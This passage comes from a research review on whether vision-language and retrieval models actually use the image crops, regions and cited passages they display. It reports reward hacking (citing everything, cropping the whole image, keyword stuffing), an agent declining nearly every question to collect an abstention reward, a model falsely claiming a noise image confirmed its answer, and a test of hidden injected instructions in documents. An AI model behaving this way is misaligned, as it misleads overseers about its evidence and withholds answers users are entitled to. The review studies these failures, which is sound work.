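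Whether a model used the text it cites also matters when the documents change. Suppose a shop's refund period has been 30 days for years and a model learned this in training. Its answers match the policy document, so checking whether the document supports them finds nothing wrong. If the shop shortens the period to 14 days, a model that relies on the document will change its answer, while one that relies on memory may still answer "30 days" and cite the new policy. A substitution test could reveal this reliance on memory before the policy changes. Small, plausible substitutions are the most relevant here, because real updates are rarely extreme.

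A developer correcting a false answer also needs to know where the error came from, because changing the documents may not help if it came from the model's memory. An attacker may even have planted the error in the documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on documents containing hidden instructions to the model, such as an order to report that a candidate had left an election. A search for supporting evidence isn't designed to find such an instruction, but ContextCite ranked it as the most influential part of the text in more than 95% of cases.

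Developers can't assume that the rates in these studies apply to current systems. Abbas and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, Khan and Bhuyan tested 7B models, and the one large model, Command R+, is now old. Among the Qwen models, larger ones generally answered from memory more often, but the largest also objected to altered passages far more often than the others. This makes it hard to predict how a much larger model would behave. Deletion-based methods and token-level contrast require the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release. Value substitution only requires editing the documents and asking again, so a developer who controls the documents can try it on almost any model.

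## Training models to mark image regions and the effect on hallucination

Researchers have tried to keep models from simply describing what similar pictures usually contain by training them to connect their words to regions of the image. Some of these methods produce a box that a reader can see, while others only change how the model uses the image.

### How a model marks a region

A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns small patches of a picture into lists of numbers. Another component converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, so it can process them alongside the question. Researchers call the converted patches visual tokens.

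The simplest way to have a model mark a region is to have it write the coordinates of a box as text. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, trained models to follow the name of each important object in their reasoning with the object's position on a grid from 0 to 1000 in each direction. When asked which blue object was closest to a brown chair, one model placed a blue mug at 131, 138, 440, 502 and the chair at 0, 2, 204, 670, then chose "cup". The user can see these coordinates, but the model predicts the digits the way it predicts any other text, so nothing guarantees that the box contains a mug.

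A mask marks the exact pixels of an object, which are hard to write out as text. In *PostAlign*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model write a special location marker instead. A separate network for outlining objects then uses the model's internal activity at that marker to produce a mask and a box.

Researchers usually score a box by its intersection over union (IoU) with a correct one:

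IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

Suppose the correct box around a kettle is 100 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The boxes share 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,400 = 13,600, so the IoU is 6,400 / 13,600, or about 0.47. A common rule counts a box as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this box would fail even though a reader could easily see which object it marks.

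IoU measures where a box is, but the words attached to it can still be false. A perfect box around a blue kettle scores 1 even if the model calls the kettle red. An invented object has no correct box to compare with. Zhang and colleagues used IoU as a training reward, averaged over a list of the objects that each question required. They did not penalize boxes for other objects, because the list might be incomplete, so a box around an invented object usually did not lower this part of the reward.

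### Why marking regions might help

Wu and colleagues checked a model's output for 500 photographs and found hallucinations in 74% of cases. When they removed the photographs, 89% of these hallucinations persisted, which suggests that they came more from patterns in language than from misreading the pictures. A model that has to locate each object should be less likely to mention a kettle merely because it sees a stove. Training on regions might also improve the model's vision in general, since drawing a box requires a more detailed understanding of a picture than writing a one-sentence caption.

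### Better answers from the wrong regions

An early version of this idea seemed to work. Two methods, HINT and SCR, used people's attention maps or written explanations to identify the parts of an image that mattered for a question. They trained the model so that its answer depended more on those parts than on the rest. The models chose their answers from a fixed list and drew no boxes.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) investigated why these methods improved visual question answering (VQA). It used VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. For example, if "white" is the usual answer to colour questions in training, a model that has learned to answer "white" will do badly on the test.

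Shrestha and colleagues trained models on the relevant regions, then repeated the training with wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on the test set.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Training with the wrong regions improved accuracy just as much as training with the right ones. Shrestha and colleagues attributed the gains to regularization, meaning changes to training that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to between 70% and 76% as the model came to rely less on habitual answers. This helped on a test designed to penalize those habits, but on the ordinary version of the dataset, where the habits still gave right answers,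 accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%.

If this explanation was right, other ways of disrupting training should work too. The researchers penalized the model for any answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the training questions. The penalty used no information about image regions, yet test accuracy reached 48.9%.

Training on the relevant regions made models somewhat more likely to rely on them. Even so, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

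The tests were part of the problem. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examined four tests with shifted answers and found that models could pass much of each one without using the relevant image region. On one of them, about two thirds of the correct answers from both models tested lacked proper grounding. Accuracy on such a test can therefore rise without the model getting better at using the image.

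Reich and Schultz also built a stricter test by changing the relevant object, for example from a cat to a dog, and asking the same question. The model that Shrestha and colleagues had used as their baseline scored 16%. After training on inputs that always described the relevant objects accurately, it scored 64%. These inputs were lists of objects and their attributes, so the result may not carry over to photographs. But it shows that better information about the relevant region can help when the test requires the model to use it.

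### Captions with boxes

Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, tested models that write boxes as text. They connected three small language models to the same image encoder and trained several versions of each, which differed only in whether the training included regions. One region task, with 640,000 examples, was to give the box for a phrase or the phrase for a box. The other, with 150,000 examples, was to write captions with a box for every object mentioned.

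The models learned to mark regions. After training on both tasks, 72% to 74% of their boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 on a standard test. But they still invented objects in ordinary captions at nearly the same rate. The table shows the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the photographs, which came from a collection the models had not trained on.

| Language model | Without region training | With both region tasks |
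|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3 mini | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 12.4% | 12.6% |

On MSCOCO, the image collection that most earlier studies had used, hallucination rates were between 3% and 4% with or without region training. Geigle and colleagues point out that most vision-language models train on MSCOCO, so tests on it probably understate how much the models hallucinate on other images.

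Earlier claims that region training reduces hallucination rested mainly on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Geigle and colleagues found no consistent improvement on these questions either. Training Llama 3 to match phrases and boxes raised its accuracy from 58% to 65% when the absent objects often appear alongside those in the picture, but lowered it from 79% to 71% when the absent objects were picked at random.

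The researchers also tried requiring models to draw boxes while writing captions. On the unfamiliar photographs, this reduced the share of invented objects by at most 2.4 percentage points, and the captions left out more of the objects present. One model described a woman who was not in a painting and drew a box for her. It also drew a box around a rhinoceros and called the animal an elephant. A reader could catch both mistakes from the boxes, but the requirement to draw them had not prevented either mistake.

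These models were small, wrote captions of about ten words, and had much less training than many other models. Geigle and colleagues could not rule out that region training would help on a larger scale.

### Learning to report that something is missing

PostAlign had much better results on HaloQuest, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Some have a false premise, such as "What breed of dog is in the image?" when there is no dog. Others ask about details that are hard to see or information that the picture doesn't contain. Wu and colleagues started with LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model, and added the parts of their method in stages. Human judges scored the answers out of 100.

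| Version | False premise | Hard to see | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 2.0 | 23.5 | 2.5 |
| Box | 8.2 | 31.1 | 6.6 |
| Mask | 6.5 | 30.1 | 7.4 |
| Box and mask | 9.9 | 33.9 | 9.9 |
| Box, mask and rejection marker | 33.2 | 38.3 | 31.4 |

The model writes a rejection marker instead of a location marker when the object isn't in the picture. For questions with a false premise, boxes and masks together added 8 points, and the rejection marker added another 23. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to report that something was missing, and the training examples of absent objects may explain part of it. For details that were hard to see, marking regions accounted for 10 of the 15 points gained.

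The difference between answering questions and writing captions may explain part of the disagreement with Geigle and colleagues. A question names an object, so the model can look for it and reject it if it is absent. In a caption, the model chooses which objects to mention. The models Geigle and colleagues trained also had no marker for an object they could not find.

But the type of task can't be the whole explanation, because Geigle and colleagues found no consistent benefit on yes-or-no questions either. The way the model marks regions also seems to matter. When Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA to write boxes as text, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose by about 2 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for their full method. They did not measure hallucination in free captions, so it is unclear whether a rejection marker would have stopped the model from inventing the woman in the painting.

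### Where written coordinates help

Newer models write coordinates while they reason. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, did better on both counting and spatial questions when trained on reasoning with coordinates than when trained on the same reasoning without them.

Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, found a narrower benefit. They trained Qwen3-VL 8B on 6,368 examples, once with coordinates and once without. The coordinates raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on one counting test and 2.6 on another, but did not significantly improve it on six tests of spatial reasoning and three of fine detail. After further training with reinforcement learning, the version with coordinates did significantly worse on three of the spatial tests. The two studies used different base models and training examples, which may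 explain why their results on spatial questions differ.

Yan and colleagues argue that coordinates help when words can't distinguish one object from another. The phrase "the red kettle" can identify a kettle, but a model counting forty identical bricks needs some way to record which ones it has counted. They also ran a control much like the one from 2020, replacing some or all of the coordinates in the training examples with random ones. Accuracy fell on counting, the one task where the coordinates had helped, and stayed about the same on spatial and fine-detail tests.

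### Rewarding answers that depend on the evidence

A model can draw a good box and still answer from habit. *Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for depending on the evidence itself. During training, the model answers a question about a picture, and software then blanks out the region likely to contain the evidence by replacing its visual tokens with the average of their neighbours. The effect on the answer is

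s = log p(answer | full image) − log p(answer | image without the region)

This is the same calculation as the necessity score for text passages. Blanking out any part of a picture can disturb an answer, however, so the software repeats the test on three other regions of the same size. It then calculates a margin:

m = tanh[(s for the evidence − average s for the others) / (standard deviation of s for the others + ε)]

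The tanh function keeps m between −1 and 1, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The margin is positive if the answer depends more on the evidence than on the other regions. With only three of those, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. The reward is

Reward = correctness × g(m) + 0.1m, where g(m) = ½[1 + tanh(m / 0.2)]

When m is 0, g(m) is 0.5, so a correct answer earns half of the main reward. It earns 99% when m is 0.5 and 1% when m is −0.5. In one example, the model twice answered correctly that a car had four wheels. It earned 0.11 when it relied on the fact that sedans have two wheels in front and two behind, and 0.78 when it counted the wheels in the picture (one at the front, two at the rear and a spare).

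Qwen3.5 9B averaged 73.8% on nine benchmarks after this training, compared with 61.2% after training on the same questions with a reward for correctness alone. The 12.6-point gap overstates the method's benefit, because the correctness reward had slightly lowered the model's average from 62.5% before training. About a third of the gap comes from one benchmark of university-level questions, where training for correctness alone lowered the score from 66% to 36%.

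On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, the same model scored 47% before training, 58% with the correctness reward and 78% with the evidence reward. The gain was much smaller for Qwen3-VL 8B, whose score rose from 72.9% before training to 74.3% with the evidence reward.

The training also made the model less likely to answer without visual evidence. One benchmark question asked for the mass of a cement truck but came with a blank image. Before the training, the model correctly chose 20 tons. Afterward, it replied that it could not tell from the image, and the benchmark marked it wrong. That reply is appropriate if the user wants to know what the picture shows, but unhelpful if they just want the truck's mass.

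The method needs little new annotation because its 15,314 training examples use the labelled object boxes already in COCO (also called MSCOCO). Nobody marks the evidence for each question, so a box is only a guess about where the evidence is. When the researchers substituted the box of a random object, the average margin fell from 0.27 to 0.02. The measurement therefore responds to the right regions, but this doesn't show that training with the wrong regions would have failed. Training with the wrong regions was the control that undermined HINT and SCR.

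### Supervising where the model looks

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Evidence*, did run that control. Their method, EASE, supervises attention, the weights that determine how much information a model draws from each visual token as it writes. If P(v) is the share of the model's attention to the image that falls on token v, and T(v) is a target that is highest over the annotated evidence, the penalty is

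KL(P ‖ T) = Σ P(v) log[P(v) / T(v)]

The penalty is zero when the model's attention matches the target distribution and grows as the model attends to places where the target is low. The target forms a smooth peak over each evidence box, with 10% of its weight spread evenly over the whole image so that the model can still use the background. Training adds 0.001 times this penalty to the usual reinforcement learning objective only for correct answers, because attention may be unreliable when the answer is wrong.

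The table compares EASE with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The averages cover eleven benchmarks, including HallusionBench.

| Model | Average, answers only | Average, EASE | HallusionBench, answers only | HallusionBench, EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 70.5 | 73.4 | 56.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 75.7 | 78.8 | 71.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 78.4 | 80.9 | 73.6 | 77.8 |

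This time the location of the boxes mattered. On three of the benchmarks, Qwen3-VL 4B averaged 81.8 with EASE and 79.6 with the answer reward alone. When Hu and colleagues placed the boxes at random or moved them off the evidence, the average fell to about 76. A slight shift to half of the boxes lowered the average by only 0.6 points. Regularization alone therefore can't explain the gain.

The model trained to mark regions also relied more on the evidence. On 1,000 new questions, hiding the evidence lowered its accuracy from 82% to 11%, about what it scored without any image. Hiding an equal area elsewhere lowered its accuracy only to 76%. The model trained on answers alone still scored 20% with the evidence hidden.

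Unlike Evidence-RL, EASE needs boxes chosen for each question. Hu and colleagues produced them automatically for about 128,000 examples. One model listed the objects needed to confirm the answer, two others located them and a fourth checked the boxes. The researchers paid outside companies about $48 for this, not counting the cost of their own computers. Three students checked a sample of the boxes and judged 95% valid. The method suits evidence that fits in a box, and Hu and colleagues warn that it may work less well for cues spread across the whole image.

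Both studies tested the models only on answering questions, so neither measured how often they invent objects in free-form captions. The nearest evidence is a comparison of written reasoning from EASE and a model trained on answers alone. GPT-5.4 mini judged pairs of responses in which both models had answered correctly, partly on whether they avoided hallucinations. It rated EASE's response better in 83% of pairs and the other model's in 5%.

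Models trained with Evidence-RL or EASE don't show their evidence to the user. Both methods use boxes only in training, and the trained model still takes a picture and a question and returns text. It may be more likely to have used the right part of the picture, but a reader who doubts the answer has no region to check. A developer could ask the model to write boxes as well, but neither method rewards it for writing accurate ones, so a box could differ from the region the model used.

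## Testing whether the image regions a model inspects affect its answer

Some vision-language models show which regions of an image they inspected. The model first receives the whole photograph, in which a small object or a distant sign may be hard to make out. To see more detail, it writes the coordinates of a box, and software crops the photograph to that box, enlarges the crop and returns it as a new image. The model can then request another crop or answer. Researchers call this "thinking with images", and each request for a crop is a tool call.

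Suppose a user asks a model what colour a kettle's handle is, and the log shows an enlarged crop of the kettle followed by the answer "black". Although the model received the crop before answering, it may have settled on "black" before requesting it, as with a post-rationalized citation. An overseer can check the crop at a glance, but that doesn't show whether the crop affected the answer.

### Correct answers from the wrong crops

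The simplest check is whether a crop shows what the question asks about. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in detailed photographs. GPT-4o judged whether each crop clearly showed any of the objects in the question. At least one crop did so in 57% of the cases DeepEyes answered correctly and 43% of those Pixel-Reasoner answered correctly, so both models often reached the right answer without such a crop.

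An overseer can catch these cases by looking at the crops. If the crop shows the kettle, the overseer needs a counterfactual test to find out whether the crop affected the answer.

### Replacing the crops

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six open models by turning cropping off, replacing every crop while the model worked, and replacing a single crop. Each replacement had the same shape as the real crop but came from a random part of the same photograph. These replacements test whether the crops affect the answer, unlike planting words in a passage, which tests what attracts a citation.

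The table shows accuracy on V\* when the researchers turned cropping off or replaced every crop. Models could request at most 12 crops, and an attempt that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. The last column comes from a separate run in which the researchers required models to answer when they reached the limit.

| Model | No cropping | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer |
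|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | – |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |

DeepEyes did equally well with real crops, random crops or none. One question asked what a glove was made of. DeepEyes wrote that rubber was a common material for gloves used with food and that it would zoom in to confirm this. The researchers returned an image of random noise instead of the crop. DeepEyes then gave the correct answer, "rubber", but falsely claimed that the image confirmed it, writing that the glove was "indeed made of a flexible material that matches the appearance of rubber".

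Thyme's result is less informative because the model cropped the image for only about one question in ten, so replacing its crops could hardly have changed its score.

Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy fell by 61 percentage points. The model often detected that a crop didn't match its request and tried again, so its average number of crops rose from 1.1 to 6.5, and 59% of its attempts reached the limit. Forcing an answer brought its accuracy back to 73.0%, so the drop doesn't mean that it needed the crops for 61% of the questions.

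That is still 18 points below its score with real crops, which Wang and colleagues attribute at least partly to the loss of useful evidence. It is also 11 points below its score without cropping, even though the model had the full photograph in both cases, so the random crops or the long series of failed requests probably confused it. Blank crops lowered its accuracy less, to 61.8% without a forced answer. In the glove example, the model treated the blank image as a technical fault and worked out the answer from the original photograph. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how a model responds to a broken tool.

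### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing one crop gives a more precise measurement, because the model has no chance to start a series of new requests. After each crop, the researchers insert the marker that opens the model's final answer and read the probability of each option. They then calculate a gap:

g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

They measure this gap before the crop, after the real crop, and after a random crop in its place. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) compares the changes:

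VEG = (g after real crop − g before) − (g after random crop − g before)

Suppose the options for the kettle's handle are black, red, white and blue, and black is correct. Before the crop, the model gives black a probability of 0.45 and red 0.35, so the gap is 0.10. The real crop raises black to 0.90 and lowers red to 0.05, for a gap of 0.85. A random crop of the kitchen wall raises black to 0.55 and lowers red to 0.30, for a gap of 0.25. The real crop increased the gap by 0.75 and the random one by 0.15, so VEG is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60.

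The random crop matters because receiving any crop can make a model more confident, which could make real crops seem more useful than they are. DeepEyes's gap grew by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so most of the increase did not depend on what the real crop showed.

The "before" terms in the formula cancel out, so VEG is the gap after the real crop minus the gap after the random one. A random crop that misleads the model can therefore make a useless real crop look helpful. If the gap is 0.50 before either crop, 0.50 after the real one and 0.30 after the random one, VEG is 0.20 although the real crop added nothing. Wang and colleagues average over three random crops, which makes the result depend less on any one of them but doesn't remove the problem. For Qwen3-VL 8B, random crops changed the gap by only 0.001 on average, so its overall score shows little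 sign of this bias.

VEG can also be near zero because the model was already certain. If the gap is 0.97 before the crop, even a perfect crop can add only 0.03. Wang and colleagues call a model's state saturated when the gap exceeds 0.95. The table shows how saturation affected the results on V\*.

| Model | Crops with VEG within 0.01 of zero | Crops requested when already saturated | Average VEG of the other crops |
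|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 81% | 37% | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 29% | 21% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56% | 64% | 0.55 |

Certainty explains most of the cases where a crop had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL 8B's answer. When the model was not already certain, only 11% of its first crops had almost no effect. For DeepEyes the figure was 73%, so its answers mostly didn't depend on its crops even when the crops could have helped.

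A crop can also mislead a model. When Qwen3-VL 8B's final answer was wrong, its average VEG was −0.20, meaning the real crops left it further from the right answer than random crops did.

VEG requires access to the model's probabilities and a known correct answer, so an overseer can't calculate it for an ordinary question whose answer is unknown. A developer can still use it to learn how a model typically treats its crops. VEG measures the model's immediate preference, which further reasoning might change.

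### Two ways to misuse a crop

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to define two failure modes. In "Calling Without Looking", the model was saturated before its first crop, or none of its crops had a VEG of at least 0.01. In "Looking Without Planning", at least one crop helped, but the model either kept cropping after it became saturated or used up its requests. They call the remaining attempts with crops "calibrated".

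| Model | No crop | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19% | 73% | 0% | 8% |
| Mini-o3 | 10% | 35% | 10% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 5% | 71% | 3% | 21% |

Cropping raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B by 6.9 points overall. The calibrated attempts, a fifth of the total, contributed 7.6 points, and the other groups slightly reduced the gain. A model can therefore score higher with cropping even if most of the crops it displays contribute nothing.

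"Calling Without Looking" is a harsh name for much of what Qwen3-VL 8B did. Zooming in to confirm an answer that is already right wastes some computation, but careful people do it too. It becomes a problem when an overseer assumes the answer came from the crop. The model's written reasoning can help the overseer avoid this mistake. In about 58% of the attempts in this group, the model wrote its final answer before it requested a crop, compared with 28% of calibrated attempts.

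Wang and colleagues suggest that both failures come from reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome. Such training gives a correct answer the same reward whether or not the crop informed it, and does not penalize unnecessary crops. They present this as a hypothesis, because testing it would require training models that differ only in their reward.

### Rewarding crops that contain the evidence

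Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) had already made part of that comparison in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, where they started from one model and trained it with different rewards. They measured sufficiency, the share of cases in which GPT-4o could answer the question correctly from the crops alone. On V\*, sufficiency was 29% with a reward for correct answers in the required format, and 8% with a scheme that also encouraged cropping but didn't check what the crops showed.

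Their own reward pays for useful crops:

Reward = correctness + format + 0.5 × s × m

Here, s is 1 if a separate model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. m is the average amount of image cropped across several attempts at the question, divided by the amount cropped in this attempt, and is capped at 2. An attempt that cropped half the average amount would receive a bonus of 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 if its crops were sufficient, and 0 if they were not. Without m, the model learned to select the entire photograph as its crop, usually twice.

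The full reward raised sufficiency to 76%. This suggests that the choice of reward affects what the crops show, but it doesn't establish that the model used them.

To test whether the model uses its crops and written reasoning, Liu and colleagues either replaced the crops with other parts of the photograph or had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the reasoning, then had the model answer again. The table shows the change in accuracy on V\*, in percentage points.

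| Model | Mistake in the reasoning | Crops replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −1.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| Model trained with the new reward | −17.8 | −3.7 |

Only the model trained with the new reward lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy when its crops changed. But the loss was small, and on HR-Bench 4K, a harder set of photographs, it was 0.6 points and not significant. Training therefore improved the crops much more than it increased the model's measured dependence on them.

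The comparison between text and crops is also uneven. The inserted mistake supports a particular wrong option, while a replaced crop only removes support for the right one. Because the written reasoning stayed the same when the crops changed, it could still describe what the model had seen in the originals. If it states that the handle is black, the model can answer correctly without the crop. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues replaced crops while the model was still reasoning. Their result for DeepEyes was much the same, so information left in the text can't be the main reason that its crops seemed not to matter.

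Hou and colleagues also rewarded useful crops, using a judge that saw only the question and what the tool returned. Their model, CodeV, both answered correctly and produced a relevant crop for 68% of V\* questions, compared with 50% for DeepEyes. The two models were equally accurate. When the researchers replaced the crops with random ones, CodeV's written reasoning changed in 83% of cases and its next action in 45%, but its answer changed in only 9%. DeepEyes's reasoning and answer each changed in 5% of cases.

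A test that recorded only the answers would have shown little difference between the two models. CodeV reacted to the wrong crops and often reached the same answer another way, while DeepEyes usually didn't react. CodeV's behaviour is preferable for an overseer, even though its original crops were often unnecessary too.

### Questions that require a closer look

V\* may be too easy to show whether a model can use its crops. For *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes, such as the title of one book on a full shelf. In 99% of them, the relevant region covers at most 1% of the image. The researchers tested nine models, including closed ones, and replaced every crop with a black rectangle of the same size.

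| Model | V\*, real crops | V\*, black crops | VisualNeedle, real crops | VisualNeedle, black crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 84% | 56% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 76% | 31% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 83% | 19% | 10% |

With black crops, the nine models' accuracy was 76% to 87% on V\* but only 7% to 15% on VisualNeedle. The same model can therefore depend heavily on its crops for one task and hardly at all for another. To find out whether crops matter in practice, a developer has to test the model on the kind of question its users ask.

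The black crops may have caused some disruption here as well, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16% on VisualNeedle when it couldn't crop at all. But real crops raised its score 40 points above that, which disruption can't explain.

A model may answer wrongly even when it finds the evidence it needs. GPT-5.4 received a crop containing the whole target in 77% of its attempts but answered only 31% correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the target about as often and answered 56% correctly. Crops counted however large they were, so the detail may sometimes have remained too small to read. An overseer who sees the right object in a crop still has to read it themselves.

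### Answers that survive the loss of the evidence

The same problem affects tests of models that process an image once, without cropping it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter et al., 2026) studied seven open models, mainly on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in an image. Randomly deleting 75% of the visual tokens lowered two models' accuracy by only about 3%, and two others showed no steady decline in accuracy as more tokens were deleted.

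The image encoder may already have spread information from the deleted tokens to the remaining ones, so the researchers also altered the pictures themselves. Blacking out 75% of the image area lowered accuracy from between 94% and 98% to between 76% and 81%. The researchers consider this a small drop for so much damage, but guessing gets half of these questions right, so a model that falls from 96% to 81% has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. A model that recognizes an object from the part still visible is also using the picture, just as people do when they recognize a bus mostly hidden by a fence.

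Removing the object is a better test. When the researchers blacked out its exact outline, the models still said in 67% to 94% of cases that it was present. The black silhouette may have revealed the object. Covering the whole box around it lowered the range to 44% to 84%.

The researchers also used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, so that the correct answer became "no". The six models they tested this way still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Silhouettes can't easily explain this result. The models probably inferred the missing object from the rest of the scene, as they might infer a kettle from a stove.

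Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and found that removing or replacing the object weakened the models' preference for "yes", often without reversing it. As with VEG, the probabilities showed an effect that was often missing from the answers. The models seldom expressed this uncertainty in their answers. When the researchers supplied no picture and added "unknown" as a possible answer, one model chose it 11% of the time and the other six almost never did.

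## How a model can earn evidence rewards without honest evidence

How a model hacks its reward depends on how developers score evidence. For example, Liu and colleagues' model earned one version of its reward by selecting the whole photograph as its crop.

### Citing everything

If a reward counts how many of the facts needed for an answer appear in the cited passages, adding a citation can never lower the score. The model's safest strategy is therefore to cite every passage its search returned, which leaves the reader to find the relevant ones.

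*To Answer or to Abstain* calls this "citation hacking" and describes a reward meant to prevent it. A language model acts as judge and gives each attempt two scores. Coverage is the share of the necessary facts that the cited passages contain. Redundancy is 0 if every citation adds something necessary, and rises to 1 if more than half are irrelevant or repeat one another. The agent makes 16 attempts at each question, and software standardizes each score by subtracting the average of the attempts and dividing by their standard deviation. It then combines the standardized scores:

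Training signal = 2 × answer + 3 × coverage − redundancy

Suppose someone asks where the designer of the Aldmoor footbridge was born. The answer requires two facts, that Ada Lorne designed the bridge and that Lorne was born in Leeds. The search returns ten passages, including one that names the designer and another that gives the birthplace. The table has only four attempts, to keep the arithmetic short. All four have the right answer, so the answer term is zero.

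| Attempt | Coverage | Redundancy | Signal without the penalty | Signal with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites all ten passages | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Cites the two relevant passages | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Cites only the designer passage | 0.5 | 0 | −3.0 | −2.4 |
| Cites only the birthplace passage | 0.5 | 0 | −3.0 | −2.4 |

Without the penalty, citing everything scores as well as citing only the right two passages, with no risk of missing one. With the penalty, citing only those two scores highest, but citing everything still scores higher than leaving out a necessary passage. At these values, an agent scores higher on average by being selective only if it finds both passages more than about 62% of the time.

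The penalty also has a drawback for readers, because the judge treats a second source for the same fact as redundant, which discourages the agent from citing independent confirmation. The paper's main experiments compare rewards for declining to answer and don't isolate the redundancy penalty, so they don't show how much padding it prevents. Zhang and colleagues' reward, CaRR, instead caps the number of cited pages and gives credit for evidence only when the answer is correct.

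### Declining without searching

An agent can also earn a reward for declining to answer by replying "not enough information" without searching. *To Answer or to Abstain* tested this with agents that earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When declining earned 0.05, an agent that had not first trained on example searches declined 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly.

The paper's own method sets the reward for declining separately for each question. With this method, an agent with the same starting point declined 25% of questions at the best setting. It answered 46% of all questions correctly, compared with 49% for an agent that earned nothing for declining. When it answered, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for the other agent.

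### Naming objects without looking

For images, a cheap way to score evidence is to check whether a response mentions things that are in the picture. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on questions where the model had to decide whether answering was safe. Before training, another model listed the visible objects, people, attributes and actions in each image, about 19 entries on average. The reward included a bonus for mentioning them:

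Bonus = 1.5 × √(entries mentioned / entries on the list)

If the list for a photograph of a kitchen has 16 entries and the response mentions four, the bonus is 1.5 × √(4/16) = 0.75. The reward also included a penalty for words that appeared neither on the list nor in a reference answer. Neither term depends on the order of the words, so "The stove stands on the kettle" scores the same as "The kettle stands on the stove".

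A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which responses to new questions showed reward hacking. The table compares this reward with one that scored the answer in the same way but didn't score visual evidence.

| Model size | Hacking rate without evidence terms | Hacking rate with evidence terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% |
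| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The test had only 320 questions, so a difference of 2.2 percentage points is seven responses. The rise at all four sizes is more persuasive than any single difference. Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to keyword stuffing, in which the model names objects to collect the bonus without using what the image shows. This is plausible, but they did not count such responses. The judge's instructions also defined hacking mainly as needless refusals and generic answers, so the rates don't measure how often models invented visual details.

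The researchers also tried a verifier that looked at the image. It gave a response 2 points if the image supported the response's main claims, 0.5 if the support was partial, and −2 if there was none. Under its instructions, a stock refusal followed by a list of objects did not count as support. On questions about charts, adding this verifier lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

Yao and colleagues conclude that evidence rewards help only when the verifier is reliable. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because they used keywords on one task and the visual verifier on another. They also used Qwen3-VL-235B as both the verifier in training and the judge in the test, so the models may have learned what it accepts. Still, their advice to leave out the visual reward when only keywords can check it seems sensible, since the keyword terms showed no benefit at any size.

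### Approving one's own evidence

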